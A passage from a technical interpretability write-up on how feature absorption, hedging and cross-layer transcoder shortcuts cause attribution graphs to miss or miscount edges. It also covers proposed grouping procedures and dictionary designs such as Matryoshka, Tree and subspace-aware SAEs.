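| Parent minus child, $f_1 - f_2$ | 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.89 |

Absorption moves an interaction to another latent but leaves the target's total input unchanged, whereas hedging changes the total and the reconstruction error makes up the difference. In the second row, the parent's latent gains an edge to a target unrelated to the parent. Over all tokens, about three quarters of this edge's attribution occurs where the child is absent. In the third row, the model's exception for the child disappears from the latent's edge, and an error node supplies the missing −0.89. Incoming edges also change. An earlier latent that writes only the child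 gets a weight of +0.23 onto the parent's latent, where absorption would make the weight negative.

The absorption test can't detect this because a hedged latent still activates. A low absorption rate in a narrow dictionary therefore doesn't mean that its edges are correct.

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained each one on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained it on another 250 million. As a control, they continued training a copy without the new latents. If the old latents had contained parts of the missing features, their decoders should shift along the directions of the new latents as those parts move out. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along random directions. They measured decoders because absorption by a new child latent would change the parent's encoder but not its decoder.

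Across dictionary widths from 128 to 65,536 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far greater at 4,096 latents and below, and was still above zero at the largest width. L0 affected hedging much less than width did. In one example, a single latent added to a dictionary of width 8,192 learned to respond to CSS style files in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use to link to such files.

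The hedging measure counts only mixing that the 64 added latents can undo. These latents enlarge the narrowest dictionary by half but the widest by only 0.1%, so the measure may miss more of the hedging in wide dictionaries than in narrow ones.

A close match between a latent's encoder and decoder directions doesn't rule out hedging either. Zhang and colleagues cite a median cosine similarity of 0.94 between the two in Pythia-160m as evidence that hedging doesn't explain their results on concept families. But hedging shifts both directions in the same way, so the similarity would be high with or without it.

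*Med-SegLens* (2026) found a similar trade-off across three dictionary sizes for a model that outlines structures in medical images. The smallest dictionary had broader latents that partly mixed concepts, while the largest had more splitting and many more latents that never fired. The paper did not measure absorption, but latents that never fire cannot absorb anything, so a dictionary's nominal width can overstate how many latents are available to do so.

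Matryoshka dictionaries absorb less but hedge more, because their smallest groups of latents have to reconstruct the activation alone, much like very narrow dictionaries.

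## Looking for the edges an attribution graph leaves out

No dictionary width guarantees that a general latent is active wherever its feature is present, so anyone who counts edges in an attribution graph also needs to look for edges that should be there but aren't. Absorption is only one possible cause of a missing edge. The model may really have suppressed a latent, the connection may run through attention, or the transcoder may have merged two steps of the computation into one, and none of these causes is visible in the graph.

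### Building and pruning the graph

Ameisen and colleagues build a separate graph for each prompt, replacing the model's MLPs with a transcoder. They add back the transcoder's reconstruction error on that prompt, so all activations and the output match the original model exactly. They hold fixed the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream, which keeps the connections between latents linear.

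The nodes of an attribution graph are the active latents at each token, the prompt tokens, the reconstruction errors and the likely output tokens. Each edge from a latent is an attribution (activation times weight), and one backward pass through the model gives all the edges into one node. This is practical because only about 235 of the 30 million latents in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku are active per token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that each graph takes from a few seconds to a minute or two for the open Qwen-3 models. An inactive latent gets no backward pass and contributes nothing, so it has no edges in or out.

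Fixing the attention patterns removes other connections. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Anthropic's researchers later described a way to break down attention in an update on Transformer Circuits Thread.

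The full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these values, the combined strength of all paths between two nodes is an entry of

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where I is the identity matrix. A node's influence is the combined strength of its paths to the output tokens, weighted by each token's probability. The pruned graph keeps the most influential nodes, up to about 80% of the total influence. It then keeps the strongest remaining edges, up to about 98% of the influence that passes through them. This leaves roughly 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges.

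Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep graphs readable. The table gives their results for one prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from non-error nodes that remain in the graph.

| Influence threshold for nodes | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
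| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) uses the same 80% threshold for nodes as Anthropic but a lower threshold of 95% for edges, so its edge counts are not comparable with Anthropic's.

Because pruning ignores signs, it can also give too much weight to an edge that absorption created. In the earlier example of partial absorption, the parent's latent received +1 from one source and −0.78 from another. The negative edge gets 0.78/1.78, or 44%, of the influence that passes back through this latent, although a clean dictionary wouldn't have that edge.

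### An absorbed latent leaves no trace

If a prompt asks which country a city is in, the graph for Chicago could have a path from "Chicago" to "United States" through a "U.S. city" latent that is active for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. For New York, the path would go straight from "New York" to "United States". A reader might conclude that the model works out the answer for Chicago but has memorised it for New York, when it could be using the same steps for both.

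The usual quality measures don't help find these missing edges. Full absorption leaves the reconstruction correct, so there is no error for an error node to represent, and the completeness score can be perfect.

The graph would look the same if the model didn't represent New York as a U.S. city on this prompt, or if it suppressed that feature. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a second prompt, a latent from outside the graph, or an intervention on the model.

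### Contrasting two prompts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared two prompts to find latents that the model had suppressed. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and asked the same about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The model apologised when asked about Batkin, and a group of "can't answer" latents was active. It answered "Basketball" for Jordan, and those latents were inactive or weaker. The researchers traced the inputs to these latents and found negative edges from latents for known people and known answers.

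They then tested this explanation by changing the latents' activations. Turning up the "known answer" latents on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, and turning them down on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it produce words that express uncertainty. But the changes had to be large compared with the latents' normal activations, and turning on the "unknown name" latents was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. The edges they found probably explain only part of the behaviour.

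Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built the comparison into the score for each latent. Let m be a measure of the model's output, such as its preference for "is" over "are". The estimated effect of giving latent i the activation it has on another prompt is

$$\text{effect}_i = \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\left(f_i^{\text{other}} - f_i^{\text{this}}\right)$$

A latent that is silent on one prompt of a pair can have a nonzero score if it is active on the other. When Marks and colleagues had only one prompt, they compared each latent's activation with zero instead, which gives every silent latent a score of zero.

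This formula gives a useful sign of absorption when applied to "short" and "snake". Suppose m depends only on the feature "starts with S", which is fully absorbed for "short" but not for "snake". Going from "short" to "snake" raises the general latent's activation from 0 to 1 and lowers the "short" latent's from 1 to 0, so their effects are +1 and −1. In a clean dictionary both effects would be zero, because the general latent is active on both words and the "short" latent has no influence on m.

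Feature splitting produces the same two effects, but that is acceptable if the aim is to correct an edge count, because absorption and splitting both turn one interaction into several edges.

### Adding a silent latent or removing an active one

If a researcher already suspects a particular latent, they can add it to the graph as a target. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this gives up one of the method's main advantages, not needing a hypothesis in advance. The dictionary may have tens of millions of silent latents to choose from.

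Adding the "starts with S" latent to the graph for "short" would show the inputs that cancel to keep it inactive. In the absorbed solution from the proof, the latent receives +1 from whatever writes the parent feature and −1 from whatever writes the child. But the "can't answer" latents also receive positive and negative edges that cancel, so this pattern doesn't distinguish an exception in the dictionary from suppression in the model. A probe for the parent feature can distinguish them, because it should still find the feature in the model's activation after absorption but not after real suppression. The added latent's outgoing edges are zero in either case, so the researcher still has to find the latent that now carries the interaction.

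Researchers who don't already suspect a particular latent could remove active latents one at a time and record which silent ones switch on. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a search of this kind for latents that are "one ablation away" from being active. For absorption, the result depends on both dictionaries, because the edge from an earlier "short" latent to a later "starts with S" latent is only as strong as the difference in how much the dictionaries absorb. If only the later dictionary absorbs, removing "short" raises the later latent's input from 0 to 1, and the silent latent switches on. If both absorb equally, it stays silent, because removing "short" also removes the first-letter information that latent had absorbed. The search is therefore least useful for two dictionaries trained the same way on neighbouring layers.

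The method of intervention matters too. Ameisen and colleagues usually calculate the changed MLP outputs once and hold them fixed over a range of layers, so latents inside that range can't affect what follows. They can let silent latents respond there by recalculating the activations layer by layer, but then errors build up. One layer after a change, the effects in the replacement model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which fell further over later layers.

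Removing the parent's direction from the model's activation should be more informative than removing a latent. In the proof, the "short" latent's encoder reads only the child feature, so the latent would stay fully active and keep writing "starts with S" after the removal. The reconstruction would then be wrong by exactly the removed direction. In a clean dictionary, the general latent would switch off and the reconstruction would remain correct.

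*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a related mismatch in transcoders. The original model computes the absolute value of each value in its input separately, and an ordinary transcoder learns this correctly. But when 5% of the data is the same input, with its first three values at 1 and the rest at 0, the transcoder learns a latent for that whole input. The general latents for the three values change direction so that they no longer fire on it.

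On the repeated input, a graph would show one latent where the model makes three separate calculations. Unlike a latent in absorption, this one doesn't represent a specific feature of the model. Small changes to the input reveal the difference, because each of the original model's outputs depends on one value, while each of the transcoder's depends on all three. Olah found that such latents appear only when the training data contains repeats and a sparsity penalty is used.

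### Why filtering by co-occurrence removes inhibition

Virtual weights exist whether or not a latent is active, so they might avoid the problem, but they suffer from interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

Olah and colleagues consider one definition that counts a weight as real if setting it alone to zero noticeably raises the model's loss (in their test, by more than 0.0001). For ten million latents, this would mean testing up to 100 trillion weights, so they compared measures that need less computation, including a weight's size, how often it has an effect, and its average attribution. These measures looked more promising when they judged them by the total importance of the weights kept than by the number of real weights found.

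Filters based on co-activation, such as ERA and TWERA, miss complete inhibition because the two latents are never active together. Partial inhibition also causes problems. Suppose that, without inhibition, a target would have an activation of 1 on 20% of tokens, and that an inhibiting latent is active at strength 1 on half of those tokens and nowhere else. The table shows the result for four weights.

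| Virtual weight | Target's activation under inhibition | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the weight from −0.4 to −0.8 makes the inhibition look weaker in TWERA, and at −1 the inhibition disappears from both measures. A co-occurrence filter is therefore most likely to delete the most effective inhibitory edges.

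Keeping every large negative weight isn't a solution either. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents from an 18-layer model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected latents that were never active together. This suggests interference, because an active source with a large positive weight should help activate its target. When the weight is large and negative, a lack of co-activation fits interference and successful inhibition equally well. Olah and colleagues also found very large negative weights in a toy model between two sets of features that never occurred together.

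Restricting the analysis to a narrow task can reduce interference without testing pairs for co-activation. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept latents that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 problems, and most of the virtual weights between them were then interpretable. A filter like this could keep an inhibitory edge, since each latent only needs to be active somewhere in the task. If the task were naming first letters, the filter would keep "starts with S", which is inactive on "short" but active on other words.

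Another approach is to learn which weights matter. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks the weights in Olah and colleagues' toy model, keeps only the highest-ranked ones and measures the loss. Its best version separated useful weights from interference more cleanly than the other methods tested, and removing the interference lowered the loss below the full model's. The toy model has only 128 × 128 virtual weights, so this doesn't show that the method would work on a large dictionary.

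A filter based on loss can keep inhibitory edges, but it would probably also keep the negative edge that absorption creates. Without that edge, "starts with S" would fire on "short" even though the "short" latent already writes the same direction. The reconstruction would then contain the direction twice, so the loss would probably rise. The edge is necessary for the dictionary to work, even though the model has no corresponding inhibition.

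### Predicting which silent latents switch on

In TopK dictionaries, competition between latents also causes missing edges. Zeroing one latent changed which latents the next layer selected in 74–89% of Li's tests, while reducing a latent's activation by 10% did so in 19–25%. A search for latents that are one ablation away from being active would therefore return long lists on these dictionaries, and most of the latents listed may have nothing to do with absorption.

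Where a standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, Li's alternative, the margin graph, first predicts how the intervention changes the score of every latent at the next layer, including the silent ones. It then selects the k highest positive scores again:

$$\hat z = \text{TopK}(p + \Delta p)$$

Here p contains the scores before the intervention, Δp their predicted changes, and ẑ the predicted activations. On a pair of SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 latents and 16 active per token, this calculation cut the median error after zeroing a latent from 0.739 to 0.121. Predicting no change gives an error of 1. Across the public pairs, 80–90% of the latents that the margin graph predicted would switch on did so, and it predicted 82–92% of the latents that switched on.

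Most of the improvement came from selecting latents again. In a comparison that averaged over interventions of different strengths, a version that included the silent latents but kept the old cut-off had an error of 0.516, against 0.033 for the margin graph. Removing many latents at once reduced the margin graph's advantage. When Li removed all 16 active latents on this pair, its error was slightly higher than the standard graph's (0.670 against 0.631).

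Better predictions of the latents did not lead to better predictions of the model's behavior. On a subject-verb agreement task, Li put each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured how well they reproduced the intervention's effect on the model's choice of verb. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the standard graph, and 0.237 for a baseline that predicted no change.

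This happens because Li's test held the reconstruction error fixed. When one latent enters the selection and another leaves, the decoder adds one sizeable direction and removes another, even if the model's own activation has barely changed. On the public TopK pairs, latents that entered or left accounted for a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own at the median. Normally, a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. A latent that switches on after an intervention therefore isn't necessarily a missing part of the model's computation.

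The same cut-off makes graphs from different dictionaries hard to compare. Li translated graphs between SAEs with different random starting values by writing each latent as a combination of several latents in the other dictionary. This recovered 85% of a graph's squared strength using all of the other graph's latents, but only 47% using just the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the difference. So some edges that appear to be missing from one graph are just below its cut-off.

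These findings concern inactive latents in general, and Li did not test for absorption. An absorbed general latent often isn't close to the cut-off, as its low rank in the Gemma dictionaries showed. A researcher who only wants to know which latents an intervention switches on can run the model again instead. For 48 interventions on a fast graphics processor, rerunning the model took 2.93 milliseconds, while the margin graph took 10.3.

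### Words that start with E

Researchers directly examined how often a small circuit in Gemma-2-2B leaves out the most important latent. They gave the model 5,000 prompts that asked for the first letter of a word starting with E. Using a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents at layer 5, they estimated how much each latent raised the score of E above the average score of the other letters. Averaged over the prompts, two latents had effects about ten times larger than the rest, so a sparse circuit for the task would probably keep only those two.

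On about 20% of the 5,000 prompts, however, some other latent had the largest effect. One example is the word fragment "Env". A circuit with only the two main latents would lack the most important edge on these prompts.

Absorption is an obvious explanation, since a latent for "Env" could have taken over "starts with E". That latent would then have to write the direction for E, so its decoder should point partly the same way as a main latent's. The researchers tested for a cosine similarity above 0.025 with at least one of the two. Only 6% of the failures met this threshold, compared with nearly a quarter of all latents in the dictionary.

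That quarter is about what chance would produce. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and a random direction would exceed a cosine similarity of 0.025 with at least one of two others about 22% of the time. The main latent for S had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with its probe direction, and most absorbing latents had similarities of 0.05 to 0.15. The shared probe component alone would give an absorbing latent a similarity of 0.03 to 0.09 with the main one. If the rest of their directions were unrelated, more than half of the absorbing latents should pass the 0.025 threshold even at the low end of this range. The result counts against absorption as the explanation for most of the failures.

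This result doesn't rule out absorption, because the test compared decoders with each other, not with a probe for E. The main E latents may match the probe less well than the main S latent does, or the remaining parts of the decoders may point in opposite directions. The two percentages are also calculated differently. The 6% is a share of prompts, so a few latents that recur on many prompts could dominate it, while the baseline counts each latent once.

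The experiment also didn't check whether the main latents were inactive on the failures, which full absorption requires, or separate the effect of a word's first letter from that of its identity. Later layers might infer the first letter E from the identity of "Env", in which case the "Env" latent would have a large effect without writing the E direction. Chanin and colleagues ruled this out for "short" by removing the probe direction from the latent's contribution. The same test on these failures would be much more informative than the cosine similarities.

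### When a transcoder skips a step

A graph can also lose a whole stage of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later layer. A latent in a per-layer transcoder writes to only one layer. If a model strengthens the same feature over several layers, a cross-layer transcoder can represent this with a single latent, which makes the graph easier to read. Paths from the prompt to the output averaged 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

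The shorter path in the cross-layer transcoder's graph may leave out a real interaction. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders showed "Copenhagen" latents activating a "Denmark" latent, and the two kinds of latent then reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder's graph did not show this interaction.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known circuit. The model has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and calculates

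$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer detect the possible differences, such as a being +1 and b being −1. One neuron in the second layer adds up their outputs and fires only if both pairs differ. The circuit therefore has two steps, and removing the second-layer neuron leaves the model unable to give the answer.

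The researchers trained both types of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the model perfectly. The per-layer transcoder learned the two steps, but the cross-layer transcoder had no active latents in the second layer. Four of its first-layer latents each activated for one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. Four others covered the false cases. The cross-layer transcoder's graph would connect the inputs directly to the answer, with no edge from the intermediate results.

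The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In Anthropic's method, the penalty on a latent depends on the Euclidean norm of its decoder vectors, concatenated across layers. If a latent writes with strength 1 to each of nine layers, that norm is √9 = 3, whereas the norms of nine separate latents of strength 1 would add up to 9. Once an early latent is active, letting it write to later layers adds little to the penalty compared with activating new latents there.

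The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same model had similar numbers in every layer. This would happen if early latents handled computation that belongs to later ones. But it would also happen if the model repeated many features from layer to layer, because a cross-layer transcoder needs to represent each of those only once.

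A case from Gemma-2-2B shows how much the choice of transcoder can affect the explanation. The model completes a passage from the MIT software licence with the word "sell". In the per-layer graph, latents for lists of present-tense verbs contribute to this word. They also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, so they seem to represent general grammar. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to these latents and looks like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the model's true circuit, so the cross-layer graph could still be correct.

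In skipping, unlike in absorption, an earlier latent replaces a later one, and neither has to be more specific than the other. Grouping related latents doesn't restore the missing step, because the dictionary may have no latent for it. A per-layer transcoder can reveal a candidate for the missing step, which researchers can test by blocking the earlier layer's output from reaching the later MLP. The behaviour should largely survive if both layers only strengthen the same feature, but it should fail if the later layer depends on the intermediate result, as happened in the toy model.

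## Correcting the count and choosing a dictionary

Absorption moves an interaction to other latents in the dictionary, so a researcher can reconstruct it, whereas an interaction that is missing because a transcoder skipped a step may be nowhere in the dictionary. The procedure below is a proposal for reconstructing absorbed interactions in an existing dictionary. It combines published methods, but nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

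### A grouping procedure

An absorbing latent writes the parent's direction and also directions of its own. The procedure separates the two before it counts anything. Let p be the probe direction, scaled to length 1. The attribution of latent i onto a target t then has two parts:

$$A_{i \to t} = f_i\,(d_i \cdot p)(p \cdot e_t) + f_i\,(r_i \cdot e_t)$$

where $r_i = d_i - (d_i \cdot p)\,p$ is what remains of the decoder direction without the parent. The steps are as follows.

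1. Form a group from the general latent and every latent that the absorption test finds carrying the parent's direction. Latents that come from feature splitting belong in it too, because they divide the same interaction.
2. For each target, add up the group's attributions along p. Add the general latent's remainder to this sum as well.
3. Apply the threshold to the sum, and count one edge if it passes.
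4. Apply the threshold to each absorbing latent's remainder, and count those that pass as that latent's own edges.
5. Check the group by ablation in the original model.
6. Report the raw count and the grouped count together, with the threshold, the text and the members of the group.

The general latent keeps its remainder because a probe rarely matches it well. The main latent for S in Gemma-2-2B had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with its probe, so only about 36% of the latent's squared length lies along p. The rest may well be part of the concept as the model uses it.

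Summing the edges has to come before applying the threshold. In the earlier worked count with three absorbed words, applying a threshold of 0.02 to each edge lost 30% of the effect. Summing first loses nothing, because the edges add up to 0.10, which passes the threshold.

Incoming edges need a different correction, because absorption changes the general latent's encoder. A researcher can replace that encoder with the probe direction p and use $f_s\,(d_s \cdot p)$ as the attribution from an earlier latent s. This removes the negative edge for the exception and restores an edge that the exception had cancelled. Correcting a transcoder's edges requires one probe on the MLP's input for incoming edges and another on its output for outgoing edges.

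The researcher has to run the ablation check on the original model, by subtracting the group's contribution from the activation and rerunning the later layers. The attribution graph can't test the group because it is linear, so subtracting the contribution there lowers the target's input by exactly the calculated amount, whether or not the group is right. If the group is right, the effect in the original model should be about as large on "short" as on an S-word with no latent of its own, and much larger than the effect of subtracting a random vector of the same length.

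### The procedure applied to four latents

Suppose a dictionary has a general latent for "starts with S" and latents for "short", "snake" and "stone" that have absorbed it completely. When one of the word latents is active, it writes one unit of the parent's direction and one unit of its own word's direction. Three later latents read from these:

- "letter S" reads only the parent feature
- "reptile" reads only the "snake" feature
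- "S-word except snake" reads the parent feature minus the "snake" feature

All weights have size 1, and an edge counts if its attribution reaches 0.5 in size on at least one word. The count includes targets that are inactive on a word, which a standard attribution graph would leave out.

| Target | Raw edges | Edges if all four latents are merged | Edges by the procedure | Edges in a clean dictionary |
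|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter S | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reptile | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S-word except snake | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The procedure gives the same count as a clean dictionary, and the edges also start in the right places. "Snake" keeps its own edge to "reptile". The last target regains its negative edge from "snake", which had vanished because the "snake" latent's contributions of +1 and −1 to that target cancelled.

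If the researcher leaves the "stone" latent out of the group, it keeps separate edges to two targets and the total rises to 6. Wrongly including an unrelated latent changes little, because its part along p is close to zero and its remainder still counts separately. It is therefore better to include a doubtful latent than to leave it out, though dozens of weak ones could add up to a spurious edge. An inaccurate probe matters more. If p has an overlap of 0.1 with the "snake" feature, the group gains a false edge of about 0.11 to "reptile", which would pass a low threshold.

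Grouping also helps with joint effects. In the earlier example, 16 pairs of latents could carry one interaction, and grouping reduces these to a single pair of groups. If a word's latent has absorbed both parents, it belongs to both groups, and the researcher can remove its two parent parts separately to see whether the target depends on both.

The main weakness is still the need for a labelled concept. Chanin and colleagues describe the cases where a general latent fails to fire as seemingly arbitrary, so a researcher can't guess them from the latent's name.

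### Supernodes, meta-SAEs and latent matching

Ameisen and colleagues already group latents by hand into what they call supernodes. Some grouping is unavoidable because even a pruned graph is too large to take in at once. One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the simplified graph, each box represents several similar latents, such as those that promote the first letter of "Digital", and each arrow represents the combined direct effect of the latents in a box. Their perturbation experiments generally agreed with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

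In the table's column for merged latents, the total of 3 is below the true count because merging the latents into a supernode hides the exception for "snake". The edge to "reptile" remains but seems to start from "starts with S". A supernode also contains only latents that are active on the prompt, so on the word "snake" it can't include the general latent, which is inactive there. The supernodes for "snake" and "sand" would then have no latent in common, and a researcher who combined the two graphs would count two mechanisms.

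A meta-SAE might find the parent's direction without labels. It is a second sparse dictionary, trained on the decoder directions of the first, so it could split the "snake" latent into a part for the word and a part for its first letter. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that used meta-SAEs and found that latents often consist of more basic parts. But a meta-SAE is also trained to be sparse, so it could repeat the absorption by giving "snake" and "stone" each a separate part that includes the letter. Its parts are therefore candidates for p that still need the ablation check.

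A third approach is to compare the dictionary with another one for the same activations. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, match whole dictionaries with optimal transport, a method for moving quantities from one set of places to another with the least total distance, weighted by the amount moved. The method moves energy from one dictionary's latents to the other's. A latent's energy is its mean squared activation when its decoder has length 1. In one version, two latents are treated as closer the more their activations coincide.

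Suvorikova and colleagues compare two dictionaries in an idealised case of absorption. One has separate general and specific latents, and in the other a single latent has taken over both roles on some inputs. They prove that the share of the general latent's energy that moves to the absorbing latent equals the share that was absorbed. In the example with three absorbed words, the same calculation assigns 70% of the general latent's energy to its counterpart and 10% to each word's latent. This identifies the group's members and their sizes without using labels.

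The match is only as reliable as the reference dictionary, since two dictionaries that have absorbed the same words would match perfectly and the absorption would go undetected. The proof also considers only the four latents involved, while in a full dictionary every latent competes for the same energy. Comparing decoder directions alone can't replace the match, since Suvorikova and colleagues show that two latents can have identical decoders and never fire together, or perpendicular decoders and always fire together.

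### Dictionaries that protect general latents

Someone who can still choose a dictionary may be able to avoid much of this work. Matryoshka dictionaries, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are the best-known option. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, in which the first 2,048 latents also had to reconstruct the activation without the others, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The training loss adds up the errors of all five:

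$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

The absorbed solution from the proof shows why this helps. Suppose the parent's latent is among the first 2,048 and the child's latent is not. On a child input, the smallest group writes only (1 − δ) of the parent's direction, so its squared error is 1 + δ². With an L1 penalty of strength λ and no other groups, the loss on that input is

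$$1 + \delta^2 + \lambda(2 - \delta)$$

which is lowest at δ = λ/2. For λ = 0.2 this gives 10% absorption, where an ordinary dictionary would go all the way to 100%. Nesting doesn't help if parent and child are both among the first 2,048 latents, because every reconstruction then includes both.

In a toy model with 20 features arranged in a tree, an ordinary SAE absorbed parent features into the latents for their children, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions almost exactly. Bussmann and colleagues also followed a latent for female words in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, it fired on "she", "girl" and names like "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the female-words latent no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a latent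 for female names with no such gaps.

On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption score of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary. It needed one latent per first letter on average, where BatchTopK needed three, so a target that depends on a first letter would have fewer edges even before any correction for absorption. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. The more serious drawback is the extra hedging in the smallest groups.

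Tree SAEs build the hierarchy into the dictionary. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, assign each latent a parent during training and let it fire only if the parent does:

$$f_i^* = \begin{cases} f_i & \text{if the parent's latent is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Full absorption between assigned pairs is then impossible, because silencing the parent's latent would silence the child's too. The rule would still allow the parent's latent to fire very weakly. A nested loss like the Matryoshka one discourages this by making the upper levels of the tree reconstruct the activation without the lower ones.

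On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had absorption scores close to those of Matryoshka SAEs and better than those of TopK SAEs. They also reconstructed the activations better than both, but had more latents that never fired. The rule complicates an edge count, because anything that switches off a parent latent also switches off all its descendants, and no edge between two layers represents this. Removing one general latent can therefore change far more than its own attributions predict.

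Cao and colleagues also describe an error that could arise in any grouping by co-activation. One of their latents fires on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Another fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", always together with weak activations of the time latent, so a co-activation test would classify it as a child of the time latent. They therefore also require the decoders of both latents to point towards the direction a probe finds for the child's concept, and the politics latent fails this requirement.

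Dalili and Mahdavi consider a different cause of splitting, which is that concepts such as the months lie on rings. If only one latent may be active for a ring, each latent covers a short arc, and halving the error takes about twice as many latents. Their subspace-aware SAE (SASA) replaces single latents with groups of six decoder directions. It keeps the 20 groups that respond most strongly on each token and puts no sparsity penalty on the directions inside a group. Splitting a ring among several groups then brings no benefit.

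The table gives each type's absorption against its baseline.

| Dictionary | Test | Absorption | Baseline | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, Gemma-2-2B | First letters, SAEBench score | 0.05 | 0.49 (BatchTopK) | 70% of variance explained, against 72% |
| Tree SAE, GPT-2 small | First letters | Close to Matryoshka | Worse (TopK) | Better than Matryoshka and TopK |
| SASA, GPT-2 small | First letters, full absorption | 8.7% | 21.4% (BatchTopK) | CE score 98.7%, against 99.7% |
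| SASA, GPT-2 small | Ten concept families, mean absorption | 23.9% | 46.4% (Matryoshka) | Same dictionary as above |

The CE score measures how well the model predicts text from the reconstructed activations, with 100% for the original activations and 0% for activations set to zero. SASA loses 1.3 points, about four times BatchTopK's 0.3. In an attribution graph built with SASA, more of the computation would start at error nodes.

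SASA's result on concept families is partly due to the scoring. Dalili and Mahdavi scored each SASA group as one unit, but scored each latent separately for the other dictionary types. If a "Monday" direction takes over from a "weekday" direction in the same group, that isn't counted as absorption. The first-letter test scores each direction separately for every type, so SASA's advantage there is better evidence. When the group size was cut from six directions to two, mean absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9% on first letters, but from 23.9% to 43.4% on concept families.

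The same comparison casts doubt on how far the Matryoshka result generalises. On GPT-2, BatchTopK had the lowest full first-letter absorption of the ordinary types, and lower than Matryoshka's, but on Gemma-2-2B Matryoshka did far better. Cao and colleagues also used GPT-2 small, but found a clear advantage for Matryoshka over TopK. The studies differ in layer, L0 and training data, and nobody has worked out which of these differences matters. It is therefore safer to measure absorption in the dictionary at hand than to infer it from the dictionary's type.

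Counts from SASA aren't comparable with the others either. With 20 active groups per token, two layers have 400 candidate edges, and each edge represents a 6 × 6 table of weights. An ordinary dictionary with the same number of active directions has 14,400 candidate edges. All three studies tested their methods on SAEs, so the methods' effect on absorption in transcoders is unknown.

### Training the connections to be sparse

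Another idea is to make the dictionary's connections sparse during training, which avoids having to choose a threshold afterwards. An early experiment on Pythia-70m did this with transcoders and SAEs. Training determined which pairs of latents were connected, and a penalty kept the number of connections low. These connections were the same for every input.

Reconstruction improved as the number of connections grew. In the run the researcher examined most closely, live latents had a median of about 100 connections, and the latents and their connections often made sense. But reconstruction was poor, partly because many latents had stopped firing. The count also excluded each latent's unrestricted input from the model's initial activations.

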